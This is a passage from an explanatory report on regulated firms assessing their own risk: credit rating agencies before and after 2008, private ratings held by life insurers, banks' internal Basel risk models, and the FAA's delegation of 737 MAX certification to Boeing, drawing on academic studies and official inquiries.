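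An analyst may have good reasons to override a model, such as a manager with a strong record, but deals adjusted for good reasons should have held up at least as well as the rest. Griffin and Tang could not observe the analysts' thinking, so they cannot prove that fees were the motive. But incompetence alone would not obviously explain why the adjustments were largest where the issuer most needed them.

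### Bad models and bad data

The opposing account is that the agencies mostly made an honest forecasting mistake that nearly everyone else in the market shared. Their models simulated how mortgage payments would flow through the tranches, and Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that such simulations are prone to error. American house prices had not fallen steeply nationwide for decades, so recent data gave little indication of how many borrowers would default together. In the CDO example above, a wrong assumption about that number is enough to make a triple-A slice worthless.

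The agencies also worked from bad information. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that firms packaging mortgages into securities knew that a significant share of the loans they had sampled fell below their own standards, and sold the securities without telling investors. Even an agency with no incentive to please issuers would have overrated those securities unless it had examined the loan files itself.

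Some economists dispute how wrong the ratings were. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed 8,615 mortgage deals to the end of 2013, covering securities without a government agency's guarantee. Their study, summarised in NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018), found that about three-quarters of the triple-A securities had practically no losses. Subprime triple-A securities, which had the worst reputation, lost 0.42% of principal on average. But losses on the small non-investment-grade portion exceeded 50%, and Ospina and Uhlig concluded that a high fraction of the ratings at A or below were inflated.

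The study's result is compatible with the commission's 83% figure, because a downgrade is a change of opinion and need not lead to a loss. It also explains why selling in the panic was so costly. By the middle of 2008, triple-A mortgage bonds from 2007 were trading at about half their face value, far below what most would eventually repay. But triple-A securities issued between 2006 and 2008 did lose about 2.3% in all, which is a lot for a grade that is supposed to carry almost no risk of loss. Low interest rates and government support after 2008 probably also kept some borrowers paying. The study covers mortgage securities, while the worst triple-A failures were in the CDOs made from their lower tranches.

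The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer-paid ratings more broadly, arguing that they give the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It also argues that even for mortgage securities and CDOs, higher ratings went with lower default rates over ten years. Correct ranking may be enough for an investor choosing between two bonds, but capital rules attach a fixed amount of capital to each grade, so the grades themselves must also be accurate. If every rating were two steps too high, the ratings would still rank bonds correctly, but banks would hold too little capital.

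Bad models and poor data probably explain most of the CDO losses, and the conflict of interest explains why so many departures from the models favored the issuers. It may also explain why the models stayed bad. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Senate investigators had published documents showing that Moody's and S&P failed to heed their own internal warnings about the mortgage market.

### Settlements

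The agencies had long defended their ratings as opinions, which American courts often protected as free speech. In the payoff model introduced earlier, this protection kept *L*, the cost of being caught, close to zero. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it agreed in a statement of facts that concern for its business with issuers had affected decisions about updating its models. Moody's settled in January 2017 for nearly $864 million and acknowledged that it had rated some mortgage securities by a more lenient standard than the one it published.

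The two payments totaled about $2.2 billion, roughly a third of the three largest agencies' 2007 revenue. Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch, all customers of the agencies' customers, had written off more than $93 billion. The payments came eight and ten years after the boom ended, long after the people who had gained most from the lenient ratings had collected their bonuses.

Congress had tried another way to raise *L* in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis. The Act removed an exemption that had shielded agencies from liability as experts when issuers quoted their ratings in a prospectus. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Since the rules for asset-backed bonds required a rating in the prospectus, the market for those bonds froze, and within days the SEC said that it would not enforce the requirement.

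### Taking ratings out of the rules

Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with other measures of creditworthiness. Bank regulators replaced the ratings-based capital requirements for securitisations with a formula that uses the tranche's position, the capital required for the underlying loans and how many of those loans are in arrears. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for brokers. These changes weakened the link between a rating agency's leniency and the capital a buyer had to hold, although other countries' bank rules still use ratings, and some large banks have permission to use their own models instead.

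Congress was less decisive about who should choose the agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker. It would have created a board, under the SEC, to assign an agency to each new structured product, such as a mortgage security or CDO, so that issuers could no longer shop around for ratings. The final Act instead told the SEC to study the idea, then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate, with the Senate's version as the default. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a round table, which took place in May 2013. The SEC has not adopted an assignment system.

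Some of the objections to assigning agencies were practical. An agency with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well, and investors might take an assigned rating as government-approved. The Gujarat reform addressed the first problem by re-measuring the auditors' work and paying them for accuracy, but the accuracy of a rating cannot be checked that early. The Senate investigators proposed a slower method, in which the SEC would rank agencies by how accurate their ratings had proved. The SEC instead made agencies publish standardised statistics on their own past performance. Issuers still choose and pay for most ratings.

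### Private ratings and life insurers

Dodd-Frank's instruction to remove ratings did not bind the states, which regulate American insurers. The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose rules still use ratings to set capital charges. In most cases, a bond rated by a recognised agency automatically receives the matching NAIC grade. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) describes this as a labour-saving arrangement, in place since 2004. The arrangement covered more than 152,000 securities in 2024.

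Much of the recent concern is about private letter ratings, which the agency discloses only to the paying party and a few others. Insurers use them for private credit, meaning loans and bonds that do not trade on public markets. The NAIC treats a private rating like a public one, so an insurer's capital charge can depend on a rating that other investors never see.

A reform meant to make capital charges more accurate seems to have increased the use of private ratings. Until 2021 life insurers' bonds fell into six categories, and an AAA bond carried the same charge as an A-minus one. The NAIC then moved to 20 categories, which raised the charge more for insurers that had been buying the riskiest bonds in each old category. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, found that insurers facing larger increases bought more privately rated bonds. If insurers wanted private ratings only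 to keep information confidential, the two groups should have behaved alike. Life insurers' holdings of these bonds grew about tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, also found that the more exposed insurers shifted towards such bonds, especially those insurers with little capital to spare. The private ratings were inflated even compared with other bonds from the same issuer.

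Economists disagree about how inflated private ratings are. Investors demanded about 1.26 percentage points more yield on privately rated bonds than on comparable public ones, but part of that gap compensates them for the difficulty of selling the bonds, which ratings do not measure. Drexler and Polacek therefore looked separately at defaults. They estimate that private ratings were about one notch too high overall (a notch is a single step, such as A to A-minus) and about three notches too high among investment-grade bonds.

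Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi studied 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025. Swedroe reports in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks* that they found privately rated bonds were about twice as likely as publicly rated bonds with the same grade to suffer a lasting write-down within a year. Three smaller agencies, KBRA, DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones, supplied about 86% of the private ratings. Lowering every private rating by two notches would have raised insurers' required capital by about $4.5 billion a year on average.

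KBRA replied in *Private Credit* that private ratings deserve scrutiny but that the evidence supports a much narrower conclusion. KBRA has an interest in the answer because it sells these ratings, but the size of the shortfall supports its position. KBRA cites total adjusted capital of about $753 billion for the life insurance industry, and the $4.5 billion shortfall is 0.6% of that. Some insurers, however, use private ratings much more than the average. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports that privately rated assets make up 36% of the portfolio at Everlake, which Blackstone owns, compared with 12% across the industry.

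Investors pay for many of these ratings, an arrangement that critics of the issuer-pays model have often wanted to restore. It produced stricter ratings in the 1970s because investors wanted to know the risk. But an insurer whose capital charge depends on the rating also gains from a lenient one, so changing who pays does little good if the new payer wants a lenient rating too.

The NAIC has begun to check the ratings itself. Since 2022 insurers have had to submit the agency's written reasoning for each private rating, and since 2024 a bond without it has received a grade equivalent to CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%. Since January 2026 the NAIC's staff and state regulators have been able to contest a rating they consider unreasonable, for instance by comparing the bond's yield with those of similarly rated bonds. According to Mayer Brown, the NAIC hoped to adopt a wider framework for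 vetting the agencies' ratings by the end of 2026 and hired the consultancy PwC to help design it. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, warns that overly conservative rules could restrict useful investment without making insurers safer.

The NAIC has gone further for collateralised loan obligations, which slice pools of company loans much as CDOs sliced mortgages. New capital charges apply from the end of 2026, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). They include an extra 11.77 percentage points for certain lower-rated tranches that make up 4% or less of the deal. Thin tranches like these can go from intact to worthless on a small rise in losses, as the BBB mortgage tranches did in 2007. A tranche's NAIC grade normally follows from its agency rating, so a generous enough rating would still spare the insurer the extra charge.

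## Banks that calculate their own risk under the Basel rules

Large banks can estimate the risk of their own loans and trades, whereas credit ratings come from outsiders. A formula turns the banks' estimates into the amount of capital each bank must hold. Banks have made such estimates for trading since the late 1990s and for loans since 2007, so this is probably the longest-running arrangement in which companies calculate the risk they pose to others.

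### From fixed weights to banks' own estimates

Banks tend to want less capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) than the public wants them to have, because deposit insurance and possible bailouts shift part of any large loss to others.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agrees minimum capital standards, which bind banks only where governments write them into law. Its 1988 accord, Basel I, sorted assets into broad classes and gave each class a fixed risk weight. Corporate loans were weighted at 100%, and a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A €100 million corporate loan therefore required €8 million of capital, however sound the borrower. Because weak borrowers pay more interest and their loans required no extra capital, the rule made them more attractive customers.

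Basel II, the revised accord of June 2004, let banks choose between a standardised approach and an internal ratings-based approach. The standardised approach kept fixed risk weights, including 100% for a company without a credit rating. In the internal ratings-based approach, as the committee explained in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), banks' own measures of risk became the main inputs to the risk-weight calculation. The most important is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within the next year. Banks using the simpler version of this approach estimate only that probability, while those using the advanced version also estimate how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted.

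For a €100 million corporate loan to a borrower with a 1% probability of default, the formula first estimates that about 14% of such borrowers would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. On the standard assumption that the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, it would lose 6.3% of its lending. The formula then subtracts the 0.45% the bank should expect to lose in an average year, leaving 5.9%, and adds about a quarter to that because a loan with two and a half years left can lose value even without a default. The resulting capital requirement is 7.4% of the loan, or €7.4 million. That is 8% of €92 million, so the loan's risk weight is 92%.

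The same steps give these figures for other estimates:

| Probability of default | Risk weight | Capital on €100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | €2.4 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | 115% | €9.2 million |

A bank that reports an annual default probability of 0.5% instead of 1% cuts its required capital by €1.8 million, or a quarter. The proportional saving is larger for safer borrowers, and halving an estimate of 0.1% cuts required capital by about a third. Underestimates are also hard to detect. In a portfolio of 200 borrowers, estimates of 0.5% and 1% differ by one default a year, so a supervisor would need many years of data to tell a low estimate from good luck.

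The Basel Committee allowed for an adjustment to the formula to encourage banks to adopt the advanced methods. German regulators therefore expected capital requirements to fall slightly for banks that switched, even if all their risk estimates were accurate.

### Testing banks' estimates against defaults

German supervisors approved the new models one loan portfolio at a time, which created a natural experiment. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans above €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 applied to use their own models, and they held about half of the loans. For several years, each of these 45 banks had some loans under the new approach and others awaiting approval. The banks estimated a probability of default for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the new approach affected their capital requirements.

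From 2008 to 2012, the averages for the 45 banks were:

| | Estimate set the capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual defaults within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Different banks often lend to the same company and should reach similar estimates of its chance of default. Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company in the same year and found that those used to set banks' capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower than those that were not.

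The gap was widest among the borrowers that looked safest, where a low estimate reduces required capital the most. In the quarter of approved loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Using the actual default rate would have raised the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending from €1.90 to €6.10. Across all approved loans, it would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

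That total is a rough calculation, and the period included a recession, when defaults would exceed even an accurate long-run estimate. But in the same economy, these banks' estimates for loans whose models supervisors had not yet approved were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. Supervisors had approved the models with the best data first, so the approved estimates should have been more accurate.

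US regulators collect each bank's risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates of 15 banks on nearly 15,000 of these loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it.

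Banks with less capital reported lower risk. For every percentage point by which a bank's capital ratio was lower, its estimates of the probability of default were 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans where the typical estimate was 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

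### Honest explanations for low estimates

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the German banks of fraud, and they consider several more innocent explanations, including the winner's curse. If five banks honestly estimate a company's risk, the bank with the most optimistic model needs the least capital, can offer the cheapest loan and wins the business. The register then records only the winning bank's estimate, so the recorded estimates would be too low even if every model were right on average.

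The timing fits this account fairly well. Banks underestimated default rates by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. They did not cut their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach, a change supervisors would have noticed.

The banks charged higher interest rates on their approved loans, though they should have charged lower rates if they believed those loans were safer. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew the risk and did not report it. Interest rates are the most limited part of their data, however. The register does not record them, so the researchers inferred them from repayment schedules and company accounts, for fewer than 12,000 of nearly 300,000 loan records.

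Rigid rules might also explain the mismatch. Supervisors discouraged banks from overriding an approved model, while loan officers could set interest rates as they liked, so the rates might have reflected newer information. If so, banks with more freedom over their estimates should have done better. The advanced version gives banks that freedom, but risk weights were lower and actual losses higher under it than under the simpler version. This comparison uses averages because there were too few suitable loans for a stricter test.

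The bias was larger at banks that needed capital more, which is the finding hardest to explain as honest error. For the same company in the same year, German banks with thinner capital reported lower probabilities of default. Plosser and Santos found the same among the American banks. To check whether such banks simply took a more relaxed view of risk, they compared each bank with itself over time, and its estimates still fell when its capital did. The link was stronger for large loans, which matter more to the capital ratio, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

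They also found that weakly capitalised banks' risk estimates explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks left out information they used in pricing. The study measures bias only by comparing banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements.

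Supervisors had to approve every German model, yet they missed a gap of this size. They were examining hundreds of models one at a time, with few defaults to test each one against, and they could not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues say their results would fit either captured or naive supervisors, and that they have no evidence of capture. The study documents a conflict of interest that supervisors lacked the capacity to check.

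But large banks gained from the rule. Only they could afford to build the models, and after the reform they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept fixed weights.

### Trading losses

Supervisors can check a bank's estimates of trading risk much sooner than its estimates of default risk, because a trading desk makes or loses money every day and defaults take years to show up. Banks report value-at-risk, a trading loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. The capital requirement is roughly three times the value-at-risk for a ten-day period. If a bank reports honestly, its losses should exceed its reported value-at-risk about 0.63 times a quarter, however much risk it takes.

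Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often trading losses exceeded the banks' own value-at-risk estimates at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.09 of these breaches a quarter before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The banks therefore overstated their trading risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis.

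The crisis surprised nearly everyone, so a jump in breaches does not by itself suggest that banks deliberately under-reported their risk. Begley and colleagues tested whether banks had more breaches after running short of capital, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than double the average. They estimate that this corresponds to under-reporting risk by about 20%. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with about four extra breaches.

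Under-reporting risk can benefit a bank partly because the penalty for breaches comes late. Supervisors raise the multiplier from three towards four once a bank has had more than four breaches in a year. A bank that is short of capital today can report a low figure, hold less capital immediately, and face the penalty months later, when investors may be more willing to supply the money. In the payoff model introduced earlier, this delay makes the cost of being caught, *L*, matter less to the bank.

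A weaker test compares banks on either side of the penalty's threshold. A bank with four breaches has good reason to avoid a fifth, but after that each further breach adds less to the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had about 2.5 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.5 for banks just below. The upper group had only 24 observations, and a model that has failed five times may simply be worse than one that has failed three times.

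Banks may also understate risk in one department to offset higher risk in another. *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting* found that banks reported lower risk weights on their loans when their trading risk was higher, especially if they were close to their capital limits. A supervisor who checks one model at a time would probably miss this pattern.

### Correcting the models

One argument for internal models is that fixed risk weights ignore what a bank knows about its borrowers, for example by requiring the same capital for every unrated company. In Germany, the approved models were somewhat better than the others at distinguishing borrowers that would default from those that would not. Like the rating agencies, the banks ranked risks fairly well but underestimated the overall level, which a supervisor with enough default data can correct.

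The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has tried to do that by reviewing their internal models. The review took about five years and included more than 200 on-site investigations. Behn and colleagues put the number of staff involved at around 100. According to the ECB (2021), the review produced more than 5,000 findings for banks to correct. The risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models rose by 12%, or about €275 billion, which requires about €22 billion more capital at the basic 8% requirement. *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks* reports that the banks' core capital ratios fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

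Andrea Enria, who chaired the ECB's supervisory board, said the review confirmed that banks across the euro area could apply internal models consistently. The review supports the claim that supervisors can find and fix errors. But supervisors had already approved these models once, and the correction took years of work by specialists whom few regulators could spare. If the errors had been random, the corrections would have largely cancelled out. The net rise suggests that the errors tended to favour the banks, although supervisors may also have looked hardest at the models that seemed lenient.

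Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or even models written by supervisors, would solve the problem. Once a model sets the capital requirement, a bank gains by lending to borrowers whose risk the model underestimates, so a model that starts out accurate becomes inaccurate as banks respond to it. The researchers suggest that simpler rules, which leave banks less discretion, might work better.

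### The output floor

The Basel Committee moved partway towards simpler rules in December 2017, when it completed Basel III, its response to the financial crisis. It raised the minimum values that banks may use for the probability of default and limited their choice of methods. It also introduced an output floor, which means that a bank's total risk-weighted assets, as calculated with its own models, may not fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach.

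Suppose a bank held only €100 million of loans to companies without credit ratings. The standardised total would be €100 million and the floor €72.5 million. At an estimated default probability of 1%, the bank's own figure is €92 million and the floor has no effect. If the bank reports 0.5% instead, its own figure is €70 million, and the floor raises its capital only from €5.6 million to €5.8 million. If it reports 0.1%, the floor raises its capital from €2.4 million to €5.8 million. The floor thus leaves room for modest shading and stops the extreme savings on safe-looking loans, where the German gap was widest. (It applies to the whole balance sheet, so a bank can offset low weights in one portfolio against high weights in another.)

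A bank at the floor cannot reduce its capital requirement by lowering its risk estimates further, which removes the motive to understate them. It also gains nothing by choosing safer borrowers, so the floor brings back the main fault of Basel I in a milder form.

The EU has applied the floor since January 2025, starting at 50%. It is 55% in 2026 and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, however, EU law lets banks calculate the floor using a weight of 65% instead of 100% for unrated companies whose probability of default the banks themselves put at 0.5% or less. This concession therefore depends on the estimates that the floor is supposed to limit. In the example above, reporting 0.5% would lower the full floor from €72.5 million to about €47 million, and the bank would again save the whole €1.8 million.

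The United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority has postponed its version of the Basel rules more than once. In January 2025 it moved the start to 1 January 2027, with the full output floor due in 2030.

The United States already has a stricter limit. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest American banks have had to calculate their capital requirements with both fixed weights and their own models and meet whichever is higher, which in effect sets a floor of 100% of the fixed-weight requirement. Regulators proposed new rules in 2023 and replaced that proposal on 19 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, each bank would make a single calculation, and the rules would rely much less on internal models. The package was still at the proposal stage in July 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*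 (2026).

The March package would also lower the fixed weights on home loans and most consumer and corporate loans. The agencies say this would support credit and keep lending from moving outside the regulated banks. If banks stop estimating their own risk, they have more reason to lobby over the fixed weights, but regulators set those weights in public and every bank has to use the same ones.

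## Boeing and the delegation of aircraft certification

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the approving on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while the company pays their salaries. Bank supervisors, by contrast, approve banks' risk models themselves, though they may miss errors. For decades the FAA's delegation did no obvious harm. Then two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

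### From appointed individuals to company units

Airlines may not fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has approved its design. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The law allows the agency to delegate this finding to qualified people outside it. A company engineer with this power reviews tests and safety analyses and signs on the agency's behalf.

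The FAA has delegated in this way for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries also do this, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month review of some 600,000 pages of records. They examined only Boeing's delegates, so they could not compare them with other manufacturers'.

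Under the older system the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. An October 2005 rule created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA had fully introduced by 2009. The FAA now authorises a company, which sets up a unit of delegates. An experienced company such as Boeing could choose the members with little FAA involvement. Boeing managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between the delegates and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists received. One engineer who had served under both systems told The Seattle Times that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

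Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. The FAA office that oversaw it had 42 to 45 staff, including about 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 members of the unit. These engineers also had their own certification work.

### Why delegation seemed safe

The ODA programme was meant to leave the familiar, low-risk work to the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best, while the FAA kept anything new or critical to safety. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

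A manufacturer also has far more to lose from a bad assessment than a pollution auditor does. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion in compensation, lost production and fines. This loss is *L* in the payoff model introduced earlier, and a company that weighed it correctly would have wanted strict delegates.

The accident record seemed to support this. From 2010 to 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline, despite more than 10 million commercial flights a year in the country. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, credits the certification process with a major part in this record. But the record is weak evidence for company-run units, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved, and many of the aircraft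 flying in those years predated the 2005 rule.

The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2015 that the FAA had no sound way to decide how many people it needed to oversee the units, and that the agency's findings often concerned paperwork errors. In 2017 three unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to replace early checks with later audits, which they thought were unlikely to find unsafe features.

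Problems with delegation had already appeared on Boeing's 787. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which judged the container unnecessary. After two batteries burned or smoked in January 2013, the FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

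### A new system in an old design

Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX, its twelfth derivative, had to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. FAA rules require smooth handling close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, found them insufficient, and turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

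MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. It acted without a command from the pilots when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had designed MCAS more carefully for a military tanker, where it used at least two sensors, acted only once each time it was triggered, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

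Boeing's choice of a single sensor depended on how it rated the hazard. FAA guidance requires failures to be rarer the worse their effects are. A "major" failure, which reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, may occur no more than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds.

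Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. One sensor is just reliable enough if the failure is rated major, but 10,000 times too unreliable if it is rated catastrophic. If MCAS needed two independent sensors to agree, both would have to fail in the same hour, or about once in 10 billion hours. Whether the second sensor was necessary therefore depended on the rating, which in turn depended on the assumption about pilots.

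Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds, but Boeing had evidence against this. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's internal documents described about four seconds as typical and the longer time as a slow reaction, which was a defensible reading of a single session. But airline pilots would be less prepared than a test pilot, and Boeing repeated the result in these documents at least six times between 2015 and 2018. At least four delegates knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required them to.

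### What the FAA delegated and what it did not know

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It had at first kept the approval of some documents, including two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the stabiliser analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the flight-control computer analysis that needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

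Boeing had meanwhile changed MCAS because test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis for the new version. One of the managers, the chief project engineer, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

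Hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The group agreed, and did not learn about the more powerful version until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the change when he made the request. FAA test pilots knew about it from taking part in the flight tests, but they did not tell the other offices.

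Boeing had strong reasons to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a delegate agreed.

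Delegates and other engineers at Boeing asked the right questions about MCAS, but nobody took their concerns to the FAA. In December 2015 one delegate asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight, another raised the danger of repeated activations and faulty sensor data, and colleagues answered wrongly that faulty data would make MCAS shut down. Boeing concluded that the repeated activations broke no real requirement and made minor changes.

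### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry did not mention this step. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft, and MCAS activated more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

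Boeing had also delivered most of its MAX aircraft with an inoperative alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It had known about the fault since August 2017. A delegate had accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020, and neither the FAA nor the airlines learned of the fault until after the Lion Air crash.

After that crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The agency told airlines how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

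### Pressure, concealment, incapacity or capture

Boeing surveyed its delegates in 2016, while the MAX was going through certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, which suggests that many delegates doubted they would be protected if they reported pressure. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Two former leaders of the MAX programme knew about them but did not consider the pressure a significant problem. The survey measures what the respondents felt, not how often pressure changed a decision, and it does not compare their experience with the system before 2005.

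Delegates voiced doubts about MCAS, so pressure alone doesn't explain what went wrong. The more serious failure was that these doubts stayed inside Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the company's procedures restricted delegates to technical questions when they contacted the FAA. The unit's 1,500 members were close to the design and could have been an excellent source of warnings, but under the rules their main role was to confirm compliance.

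Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee in September 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed the system to the FAA by name and described it as new, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. The documents support part of this. But in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than the discount Boeing might have owed Southwest alone, although the full settlement was more than $2.5 billion.

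PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that international reviewers believed Boeing had withheld key information and the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. These problems reinforced each other because the FAA relied on Boeing to point out what mattered. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident, and that Boeing's unit did not ensure that its delegates were adequately independent.

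The committee's staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Their best evidence comes from disputes that FAA managers settled in Boeing's favour. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, thought the MAX's rudder cable had too little protection against fragments from a broken engine, but managers accepted the design. In February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office refused to let the company remove copper foil that protected the 787's wings against lightning. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision within a week. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil.

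Managers may overrule their staff for good reasons, and the committee does not show that either decision caused an accident. Both disputes concerned systems other than MCAS. Before the first crash, the FAA's specialists did not know enough about MCAS to argue about it. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to respond.

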